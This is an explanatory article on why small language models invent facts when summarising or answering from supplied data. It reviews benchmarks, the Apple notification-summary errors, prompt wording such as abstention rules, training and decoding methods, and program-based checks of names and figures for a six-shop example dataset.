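Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard tests whether models can write long answers based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models first disqualify any response that doesn't properly address the request, so a model gains no advantage by saying very little. They then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. The original version averaged the verdicts of three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because a judge might favour its own company's models.

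Such favouritism seems modest. When Tamber and colleagues tried three judges on the same responses, the number of hallucinated responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash ranged from 31 to 71 out of 511, but it always ranked first or second of three.

In early FACTS results, the lighter model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lenz, a fact-checking site, lists scores of 82.9% for Flash and 80.0% for Pro. Google has not published the size of either model, and both are now several generations old.

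A ranking by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) has a separate faithfulness score, which also shows little difference between smaller and larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both scored 84 out of 100, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 96 and the larger o3 scored 100. All the published faithfulness scores are multiples of 4, which would fit a test of only 25 items. If so, o4-mini and o3 differed by one item.

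### News alerts on the iPhone

Apple Intelligence uses a small model to summarise whatever notifications reach a person's phone, condensing a stack of alerts from one app into a line or two. In June 2024, Apple said the on-device model had about 3 billion parameters, compressed to less than 4 bits each on average. Apple adapted the model to the task by training it on summaries that larger models had written, after filtering out the poor ones. Wee and Baghdadi found that training on a larger model's answers made a small model guess more on trivia questions, but there is no evidence that such training caused errors in Apple's product.

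In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a summary that appeared under the BBC's name and falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. A month earlier, a summary of New York Times alerts had wrongly announced the arrest of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for him.

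In January 2025 another summary of BBC news named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before the final had begun. The original alert was about his victory in the semi-final. Littler went on to win the championship, but the summary's claim was still an invention when the phone displayed it.

Apple first promised to label the summaries as written by its software. In mid-January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its software. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

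These cases show that a small model in a widely used product invented news when summarising short supplied texts. They do not show how often this happened, because the public reports do not include the total number of summaries that phones displayed. The number of errors is also uncertain, because readers are more likely to notice a false report of a suicide and send it to a journalist than to notice and report a wrong time in a summary of delivery messages.

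The cases also provide no evidence on whether the model's size caused the errors, because nobody published a larger model's summaries of the same alerts. Other features of the product could have caused them. A summary of several alerts may merge two unrelated stories, and a summary limited to a line or two has little room to distinguish a warrant from an arrest.

A fair test would give a random sample of alert stacks to both a small and a larger model, with the same length limit, and have people mark the errors without knowing which model wrote each summary. The larger model would not necessarily make fewer errors. On FaithBench's news summaries, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made errors equally often.

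## Instructions to use only the data

Users who cannot retrain a model can still change the prompt. Repeating the restriction seems to have little effect. For example, the average faithfulness score barely changed when Kochelka and colleagues added a statement that every supplied fact was authoritative. Telling models what to do when information is missing can greatly reduce invention, but it also makes them decline questions they could answer from the data.

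### Permission to abstain

The most direct test on small models comes from Setiawan, who gave Phi-4 mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B the same questions under three instructions. The first told them to answer only from the supplied passages. The second added that they should abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The third also told them to reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient. These are the average shares of questions that the models answered:

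| Instruction | Evidence missing | Evidence present |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 6% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if they are insufficient | 0.3% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 78.5% |

Most of the reduction in the first column came from Phi-4 mini on one of the two question sets, where its rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0% and then to 0%. Every other combination of model and question set was below 4% even without the abstention rule. All three instructions required the models to choose between "answer" and "abstain", which may explain these low rates.

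The abstention rule also turned 378 answers into abstentions when the evidence was present. About 205 of those answers had been wrong, but 173 had been correct, which is about 6% of all the answerable questions. When the evidence was missing, the rule prevented inventions on a similar share of questions, also about 6%.

Having the models first reason about whether the passages were sufficient had little effect except to make them decline more questions they could answer. In another condition, Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with irrelevant ones but kept the evidence. Under the plain abstention rule, the models declined 8.7% of the questions they were known to be able to answer, and this rose to 11.5% when they also reasoned about sufficiency.

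### "Don't make it up"

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested a harsher instruction on much longer texts. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. Of the 30 questions in each quiz, some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and others tested whether the model would invent something absent from the story.

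The standard prompt told the models to give the most logical answer that clearly followed from the text. The stricter prompt added the reply "Not mentioned in the text or story", prohibited any assumption, and ended "Don't make it up." Ebrahimzadeh and Salili varied the length of the text and the position of the facts, which gave 100 quizzes per model for each prompt. The table shows the scores with the standard prompt and then with the stricter one:

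| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Avoiding invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% / 98.0% | 98.5% / 98.9% | 86.5% / 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% / 90.3% | 95.8% / 92.1% | 74.1% / 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% / 78.8% | 58.5% / 58.0% | 83.2% / 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% / 98.7% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 86.7% / 91.2% |

The stricter prompt clearly helped two of the four models. DeepSeek improved with almost no loss elsewhere, while GPT-5 mini had the largest gain and the largest losses. At its maximum length of 272,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini's score for avoiding invention rose from 73% to 90%, but its score on stated facts fell from 89% to 72% and its score on inferences from 88% to 68%.

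In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through texts of the maximum length in nine patterns. In two of these patterns, the stricter prompt raised GPT-5 mini's score for avoiding invention to 100%, from 80% and 70%. The model avoided invention by declining to answer anything, so its scores on stated facts and inferences fell from 60% to zero in both patterns. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also attribute a total failure in a third pattern to the stricter prompt, but GPT-5 mini scored zero there with the standard prompt too.

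These collapses are less certain than they look from the percentages. The model answered all 30 questions in a single reply, so each pattern tested each prompt only once. Across all nine patterns, the average score for avoiding invention rose from 70% to 91%, while the average for stated facts fell from 72% to 49%.

The experiment also added a way to decline and a prohibition at the same time, so it can't show whether "Don't make it up" has any effect of its own. None of the four models is known to be small, so the results are a reason for caution with small models but don't show what to expect from them.

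### When "cautious" backfired

An instruction to be careful can even increase invention. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained Orca 2, a pair of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on answers written by larger models. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Orca 2*, compared the models with and without a "cautious" system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. GPT-4 judged how often their output contained unsupported information:

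| Task | 7B, no message | 7B, cautious | 13B, no message | 13B, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on medical conversations | 27.5% | 21.3% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| Answers from web documents | 15.4% | 35.8% | 11.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries of meetings | 16.2% | 55.2% | 11.7% | 48.9% |
| Average | 19.7% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 29.0% |

The message said, "You are a cautious assistant. You carefully follow instructions." It also told the model to be helpful, harmless and ethical. It did not mention staying within the source or declining to answer.

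The cautious message probably backfired because of how Orca 2 was trained. To produce the training answers, Mitra and colleagues gave a larger model detailed instructions on how to reason through each kind of task. They then replaced those instructions with the cautious message before training Orca 2. The small model thus learned to associate the message with step-by-step reasoning, not with restraint. Mitra and colleagues found that the model sometimes added to the source's information while reasoning, then included the additions in its summary. These additions were often true, but the source did not support them.

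The same message improved some other results. On DROP, a test that requires calculating or sorting with facts from a passage, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 58.0% to 70.9%. Its score on RACE, another reading test, fell from 82.9% to 79.2%. Reasoning mode had a similarly mixed effect on most of the Qwen models in PFaithBench.

The Orca 2 result shows that a model may not respond to a vague instruction as its user intends. It does not show that the word "cautious" increases invention in current models, because Orca 2 is now three years old and its response to the message depended on unusual training.

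### One rule among many

A "use only these data" rule is often one of many in a prompt that also sets the tone, length and layout. Eliav tested how well models cope with long lists of rules by asking them to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, such as a word limit and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules. These are the shares of essays that followed all of them:

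| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no essay followed every rule, though the models may still have followed most of them. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it has about a 1.7% chance (0.95⁸⁰) of following every rule in a set of 80. It could still follow a rule to use only the supplied data in 19 replies out of 20.

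None of Eliav's rules restricted where facts could come from, and none of the models is known to be small. That a model can overlook a data-only rule when it is given with others is therefore only an inference, though the results do support keeping lists of rules short.

Whether the rules were in a bulleted list or plain text made little difference. Their position mattered more, but the effect varied by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system message to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

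### Offering "not in the data" as a reply

Giving a model the exact words for declining tells it that declining is allowed and how to phrase it. This can greatly increase how often small models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. Adding one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

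The line must also have suppressed many correct answers. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got 35% to 61% of the questions right, but with the line they attempted only 9% on average. These were trivia questions without supplied data, so the size of the effect may be different when the answer is in a supplied table.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to working from supplied data. Three commercial models had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of statements. Every question had a definite answer, but adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average.

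When Ling and colleagues removed the option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models could probably work out about a third of the answers and guess the rest (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66).

The models abstained almost as often when a random word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown" as the option, because they treated the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option had little effect on questions with four choices. Among the Gemma 4 models trained to follow instructions, the smaller ones abstained more.

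For the six shops, the greatest risk may be in yes-or-no questions. A small model allowed to answer "not in the data" might do so when asked whether Mill had more visitors than Park, even though both figures are in the list.

### Stating what is missing

A user can list missing information in the dataset itself, for example with the line "Not recorded: customer spending". The model can then copy that line like any other fact, without having to notice the gap.

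The closest test involves search. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the articles needed to answer a question from a search index, so that a normal search returned only irrelevant passages. The table shows how often Qwen3 8B abstained on questions from ordinary web searches and on questions that require two linked facts:

| What the model received | Web questions | Linked facts |
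|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| The same, plus a system rule to answer "unknown" without evidence | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| The same, plus a warning of low confidence | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| An empty list of results | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| A notice that the search found nothing reliable | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| The notice, plus advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 94.9% | 98.7% |

The system rule did not reduce correct answers when the evidence was available. The model's accuracy on web questions was 31.5% without the rule and 32.7% with it. The notice did not reduce correct answers either, but only because the researchers limited it to questions they knew were unanswerable. An automatic detector that predicted when a search had failed raised abstention to only 25.7% on both sets of questions.

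Someone who supplies a table can see which columns it lacks, so they don't need a detector. But this experiment supports a "not recorded" line only indirectly. An empty list worked almost as well as the notice, so most of the gain probably came from removing the irrelevant passages. In a list of shops, the other figures would stay in the prompt and could still lead the model to a wrong answer.

The system rule raised Qwen3 32B's abstention rate on the web questions by 12.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never abstained after seeing the notice and correctly answered 46% of the unanswerable web questions from memory.

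### Quoting, extracting and citing

Another technique is to make the model copy the relevant rows before it answers. The figures then appear right before the answer, so the model doesn't have to find them in a long prompt while also writing a sentence. If no row fits, this step may also make it more obvious that the data is missing.

The available evidence does not show that instructions to use only the data work for small models. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared quoting evidence before and after answering, mainly to test whether strong models of the time could quote reliably. They usually could, but quoting first often led to lower scores, for example 0.743 against 0.790 on one dataset. This may be because a badly chosen quotation steers the answer.

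A stricter version splits the work into two requests. In the first, the model extracts the facts into a list, which a person or program can check. In the second, the model writes from that list without seeing the original data. This should leave fewer irrelevant figures for the model to confuse, but if the first step omits Park, the second can't restore it.

No published study appears to compare one-step and two-step reports by small models. The best indirect evidence is from Akinrele and colleagues, whose models rejected more unsupported assumptions when given selected extracts instead of full patient histories, but those models did not choose the extracts themselves.

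*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses one prompt to have the model write an answer largely in the words of the source, and another to have it review the draft and ask for more copying if the overlap is too low. Copying should leave less room for invented details, but a report made mostly of copied rows may be of little use to someone who wanted a summary.

Citing row numbers doesn't prevent invention, because a model can attach a valid row number to a false statement. It does let a reader check the statement quickly, for example by comparing "Station had 90 thousand visitors (row 2)" with row 2, where the figure is 80. None of the studies discussed so far tested whether asking for row numbers makes small models invent less.

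### Examples of abstention

A prompt can include a few solved examples, including some where the answer is "not in the data". Models tend to continue a pattern in the prompt, so these examples can show them when and how to decline. There appears to be no published test of this on small models with supplied data.

Two earlier findings are reasons for caution about including examples in the prompt. Kasner and Dušek saw models copy names from a sample record into reports on other records, so a model shown an example about a fictional café could add that café to its list of shops. Mitra and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that larger models gained more from examples than small ones such as Orca 2. If a user includes examples, at least one should show a question that can be answered from the data, because seeing only abstentions could teach the model to decline everything.

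### Threatening a penalty

A penalty for wrong answers is meant to discourage guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, a model should then answer only if it is more than about 99% sure. To do this, it has to estimate its own chance of being right and compare it with that threshold.

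Moon found almost no sign that small models abstain more when the prompt states a higher confidence threshold. The prompts said that abstaining would earn a fraction of a point equal to the threshold, which is equivalent to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it.

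In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that a given answer was correct. If that probability is 80%, for example, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means strictly following it, so misjudging their own knowledge was only part of the problem.

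According to Moon, four leading large models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, so small models may lack this ability. But even those large models would have scored better at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by declining every question. For a small model, stating a penalty is therefore less promising than telling it what to reply when information is missing.

### A prompt for the six shops

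The left column of this table is a complete prompt, read from top to bottom. The right column gives the reason for each line.

| Prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Visitors in the year, in thousands: Harbour 90, Station 80, Market 70, Mill 60, Park 55, Bridge 45. All shops together, by quarter, in thousands: first 102, second 98, third 101, fourth 99." | Kasner and Dušek found that models guess missing units. |
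| "Not recorded: customer spending, opening dates, quarterly figures for single shops." | Chandradevan and colleagues raised abstention far more with a notice in the search results than with a system rule, but the notice replaced the misleading text. |
| "Write a short report using only these data. You may calculate totals, differences and averages." | The second sentence allows correct derivations, which a ban on all inference would rule out. |
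| "If something I ask for is missing, write 'Not in the data' for that part and complete the rest." | An abstention rule reduced invention in Setiawan's test, and Moon found a large effect from naming the reply. Completing the rest is meant to limit over-abstention, but no study above tested that wording. |
| "Describe a trend only if the quarterly totals show one. 'No clear trend' is a valid finding." | This gives the model an alternative to inventing a trend. There is no direct test. |
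| "If I ask for more shops than the list contains, give only those in the list." | A similar instruction stopped the average increase in list length in Barali and Paudel's test, but the models then missed more true items. |
| "After each sentence, name the shops or quarters it is based on." | This makes the report easier to check, whether or not it reduces invention. |

The prompt has no penalty, worked example or general call for caution, because the evidence for using these with small models is weak or unfavourable. It is also short because of Eliav's results. Setting the temperature to 0 as well would probably make little difference.

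Starting a new conversation is safer than adding the prompt to an old one. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a confident claim in an earlier assistant message made a Gemma model abstain 31.9 percentage points less often when the evidence was neutral. When a user insisted on a claim instead, abstention rose by 21.1 points for a Qwen3.5 model and 41.3 for gpt-oss, perhaps because the user was also asking the model to confirm something it could not verify.

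No one has tested these lines together, so a user should try them on the model they plan to use. One check is to ask for Mill's visitor count 20 times with the full list and 20 times with Mill's figure deleted, then repeat both sets without the line about "Not in the data". If that line stops the model from inventing figures but also makes it decline to answer when Mill's 60 thousand is in the list, the wording needs to change.

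## Changes to training, decoding and checking

A model may not follow even a well-written prompt. Developers can instead change the model's training, change how the software picks each token, have code insert the figures, or check the text afterwards. Training on the same questions with and without the evidence roughly doubled the strict accuracy of three small models. Code can guarantee that every figure in a report comes from the data, but none of these methods guarantees that the sentence around a figure is true.

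### Training on good and bad summaries

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to prefer a faithful summary to an unfaithful version of it. They made the unfaithful version by having a language model replace names and other details with false ones, then reword one or more sentences and add unsupported information.

Each training example contains a source text, the good summary and the bad one. The method, direct preference optimisation, compares the probabilities that the model gives the two summaries before and after training:

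margin = ln [P_new(good) / P_old(good)] − ln [P_new(bad) / P_old(bad)]

Training adjusts the parameters to increase the margin. If it doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the bad one, the margin is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39.

Lakara and colleagues tried this on four Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o split each new summary into single statements and checked them against the source. The table shows the share of statements that it found supported:

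| Model | Before training | Trained on good summaries only | Trained on good and bad summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The two smallest models improved by the most percentage points, but they also started with the most errors. At every size, training removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the unsupported statements. For the 3B and 7B models, training on both good and bad summaries worked no better than training on good ones alone.

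Size mattered more than training in this test, since each untrained model was more faithful than the trained model one size below it. The completeness ratings from GPT-4o stayed about the same or rose, so the models did not improve by writing less.

The result also depended on what was wrong with the bad summaries. For the 0.5B model, false details plus a little unsupported text gave the 77% in the table. False details alone and false details plus a lot of unsupported text both gave 71%, slightly below the 73% from good summaries only. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a heavily damaged summary differs in style, so the model learns style instead of faithfulness. That could explain the 71% with a lot of unsupported text, but not the 71% with false details alone, which change the style least.

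The cost is moderate for a company and high for an individual user. The experiments used eight graphics processors with 23 gigabytes of memory each to train only a small set of added parameters.

### Training that made a model invent figures

Training on reports can also make invention far worse. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained Mistral 7B on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They then had it summarise 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. Their checking program found invented amounts of money in 5.4% of the summaries before training and 82.5% after.

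On the texts without amounts, the rate rose from 0.8% to 96.7%. The model had learned stock phrases and repeated them whatever the text was about. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%.

Teaching the model arithmetic did not help it leave figures out. Li and Liu added 500 training examples of financial questions and 2,000 of calculation, and the rate rose to 90.8%. (The abstract gives 98%, but the detailed results support the lower figure.) Calculation training alone did improve arithmetic, raising the share of answers within 1% of the correct value from 0% to 32% on 50 problems.

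The amount of training does not explain the increase. When Li and Liu trained a model on 3,500 examples of financial writing and no arithmetic, the rate was 64.6%. However, this model sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less room for invented amounts.

The calculation examples never showed when to leave a number out. If every example report on a shop includes average spend, a model may learn to include it even when the dataset does not.

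### Balancing answers and abstentions

Zhang, Peng and colleagues used the paired texts of PFaithBench to teach models when to answer and when to abstain. In their reinforcement learning method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

When the text was insufficient to answer the question, abstaining earned +1 and answering earned −1. When it was sufficient, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Unlike ordinary grading, this scheme penalises guesses when the evidence is missing.

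The mix of training examples largely determined what the model learned. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark:

| Share of examples with sufficient text | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49% | 9% | 33% |
| 0% | 5% | 74% | 0% |
| 25% | 16% | 16% | 53% |
| 50% | 13% | 14% | 62% |
| 75% | 37% | 6% | 49% |
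| 100% | nearly 100% | 0% | 0.3% |

A model trained only on questions that the data can answer may never abstain. Training only on abstention had the opposite effect.

Training on a balanced mix of sufficient and insufficient texts can still fail if the two kinds come from different sources. In one experiment, all the sufficient texts came with questions that required several passages, and all the insufficient ones came with questions about a single passage. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 63% of the multi-passage questions when the evidence was missing, and declined 62% of the single-passage questions when it was present. Swapping the sources reversed the pattern, which shows that the model had learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence.

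The same shortcut could arise with business data. If all the training examples of declining to answer are about staff and all the examples of answering are about shops, a model may learn to decline questions about staff.

Using both versions of each question removed this shortcut. The table shows the results before and after training on such pairs:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
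|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% → 20% | 11% → 19% | 26% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% → 17% | 32% → 14% | 28% → 58% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% → 9% | 19% → 18% | 45% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 14% | 9% → 12% | 33% → 64% |

Without training or reasoning mode, the larger models in PFaithBench had strict accuracies of 47% to 58%. All four trained small models reached that range, and two exceeded it. This strongly suggests that size does not set a firm limit on how well a model can tell whether the evidence is there.

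Part of the gain could come from familiarity, because two of the benchmark's four parts use the same question collections as the training data. But the models also improved on the other two parts, which came from a collection they had not trained on. On that collection's passages about real facts, Llama 3.1 8B's strict accuracy rose from 45% to 76%.

The training required about 4,000 pairs of texts. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following mostly rose or fell by a few points. The largest model that Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained has 8 billion parameters. All the training questions had short answers, so the gains may not carry over to full reports.

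### Right answers from unsupported reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through a false step. A model asked which of the six shops was busiest might wrongly state that Mill had only 40 thousand visitors, rule it out, and still correctly answer "Harbour". Training that rewards only the final answer would also reward the model for stating the false figure.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found that this is common in small reasoning models. They gave two models news articles and questions, and had Qwen3 32B check the answers and every sentence of the reasoning:

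| Model | Answer supported | Key reasoning steps all supported | Entire reasoning supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 39% | 6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92% | 53% | 28% |

The last column exaggerates the problem, because one irrelevant sentence makes all of the reasoning count as unsupported. The middle column counts only the steps that mattered most for the answer.

These errors can show up in answers to later questions. Nie and colleagues took cases where a model gave a right answer but made a false step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about that step. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of the new questions and Qwen3 to 49%. The researchers used the hardest of five questions for each case, so the rates for ordinary follow-up questions would be lower.

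The FaithRL training method rewards individual sentences of reasoning. When the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1. When the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so training can compare the bad continuation with a new one.

The sentence rewards led the models to collect points by writing true sentences that added no information, so Nie and colleagues subtracted points for repetition.

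The table shows the share of supported answers, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Untrained | Rewarded for right answers | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Training that rewarded only right answers made Qwen3 1.7B clearly less faithful. FaithRL improved all three models, but the two Qwen models gained only 1 to 2 points. For Qwen3 1.7B, training it to imitate a larger model's answers worked about as well as FaithRL, at 91.3%.

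FaithRL had more effect on the reasoning itself. When the DeepSeek model's answer was correct, training reduced the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning from 21% to 8%. Most of the improvement in its answers came from rewriting the bad continuations. Without that step, only 67.2% of its answers were supported, barely more than before training.

The sentence checker was a version of HHEM, Vectara's detector, which performs poorly on hard summaries, so some of the rewards were probably wrong. Training Qwen3 1.7B with FaithRL took 29 hours of processor time, compared with 36 for rewarding answers alone, because the model wrote far less. The texts in these experiments were meant to contain the answers, so the results do not show whether FaithRL helps a model abstain when the answer is missing.

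### Raising the probability of tokens in the data

Context-Fidelity Boosting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At each step, Zhang, Ye and colleagues add a boost to the logit of every token that occurs in the supplied text:

- new logit = old logit + δ, if the token occurs in the supplied text
- new logit = old logit, if it does not

The software then turns the logits into probabilities as usual, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

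Suppose a model has written "Station had" and has three candidates for the next token. The correct figure is 80, and 90 belongs to Harbour. The figure 85 is not in the list. With made-up logits and a boost of 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Old logit | Old probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (invented) | 2.0 | 52% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 80 (correct) | 1.4 | 29% | 3.4 | 52% |
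| 90 (Harbour's) | 1.0 | 19% | 3.0 | 35% |

The boost makes the invented figure much less likely and the correct figure the most likely. It also makes Harbour's figure of 90 more likely, because that is in the list too, so a fixed boost reduces invention but not misreading.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues also tested two adjustable versions. One sets the boost according to how much the supplied text changes the model's probabilities:

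δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures that change. With limits of 1 and 3 and D = 0.5, the boost is again 2.

The other version multiplies that boost by a relevance score for each token. The score combines how much attention the model gives the token in the supplied text with how close the token's meaning is to that of the whole text. If "80" scored 1.5 and "90" scored 0.5, their boosts would be 3 and 1, and the probability of "80" would rise to 85%. But this helps only if the model is already attending to the right row.

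Figures are a hard case for the method because Gemma 4 and some other models write numbers one digit at a time. The data on the six shops contain every digit except 3, so a fixed boost would favour both digits of an invented "14" as much as those of a correct "80".

The smallest model tested was Mistral 7B. The main comparisons are with other decoding methods, not ordinary decoding. Three people rated the outputs for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The version with relevance scores averaged 4.31, compared with 4.03 and 3.82 for two other methods.

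The results were much worse when the supplied text contradicted the model's memory. On passages with swapped answers, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer about 35% of the time with the fixed boost, against 86.5% with the best rival method. Gema and colleagues measured 60.6% for the same model with ordinary decoding on a similar test. Differences in prompts and scoring could explain part of the gap between the 35% and 60.6% results, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the boost to stop the model from answering from memory.

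The method also needs access to the logits, which many commercial services do not provide. On news summaries, the fixed boost took an average of 1.4 seconds per text, and the version with relevance scores took 10.4 seconds.

### Figures filled in by code

Another approach is to stop the model from writing figures at all. The model writes a placeholder, and a program replaces it with the value from the data:

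| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| The model writes | Station had {station.visitors} thousand visitors. |
| The program displays | Station had 80 thousand visitors. |

The program copies the value exactly, so the model cannot turn 80 into 85. A placeholder can also contain a calculation, such as the sum of the four quarterly totals. For a large table, the model can write a database query, and the database returns the result.

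*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on writing text with placeholders, which a program then filled from the data. In 20 basketball reports, more than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field. In the main tests, at most 4% of texts contained a placeholder that the program could not fill, for example because the field did not exist. Such a failure is visible to the reader, unlike an invented figure.

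Requiring placeholders as a safeguard may reduce answer quality more in weaker models. On 32 questions about companies, the requirement lowered the share of acceptable answers from 94% to 66% for GPT-3.5 and from 94% to 88% for GPT-4. Neither model is known to be small, so small models would need to be tested separately. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.5% when code did the calculation.

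Placeholders also let a reader trace each figure to its source. In a study with 60 people, this made checking a report 20% faster, but people did not find more errors.

Several things can still go wrong:

- The model can pick the wrong field. "Station had {harbour.visitors} thousand visitors" displays Harbour's 90.
- The right value can appear in a false sentence, such as "Visits grew steadily to {q4.visitors} thousand in the fourth quarter".
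- The model can ignore the placeholders and write a figure of its own, such as "14 dollars".

A program can catch numbers that don't match the dataset. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* uses placeholders to make checking easier, whereas *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a rule for every displayed number. The model attaches each number to a specific entry in the data, and a separate program compares the two. The display marks the number as verified if they match and flags it if they don't. A number with no entry attached is not marked as verified. The protocol checks numbers, not sentences, so a correct figure such as 99 thousand would still be marked as verified in a false claim about steady growth.

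### Tracing every name and number

A program can also check a report that the model wrote in the ordinary way. For the six shops, it could work as follows:

1. Store each figure with its shop or quarter and its unit.
2. List the permitted calculations, such as totals, differences, averages and counts.
3. Extract every name and number from the report, and convert them to a standard form, so that "80,000" and "80 thousand" match.
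4. Flag any name that is not in the data.
5. For each number, identify the shop or quarter it describes and its unit. Accept it if it equals the stored figure or the result of a permitted calculation on those entries, allowing for rounding.
6. Flag every other number.

Here is a paragraph to check:

> The six shops had 400 thousand visitors in the year. Harbour was the busiest, with 90 thousand, and Station also had 90 thousand. Castle had the fewest. The average visitor spent 14 dollars. Visits grew steadily, reaching 99 thousand in the fourth quarter.

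The program produces these results:

| Item | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| six shops | Count of shops: 6 | Accepted |
| 400 thousand | Sum of the four quarters: 400 | Accepted |
| Harbour, 90 thousand | Harbour: 90 | Accepted |
| Station, 90 thousand | Station: 80 | Flagged |
| Castle | No such shop | Flagged |
| 14 dollars | No amounts of money | Flagged |
| fourth quarter, 99 thousand | Fourth quarter: 99 | Accepted |

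The program catches three errors but misses the false claim of steady growth. The correct figure that follows may make the claim look more reliable.

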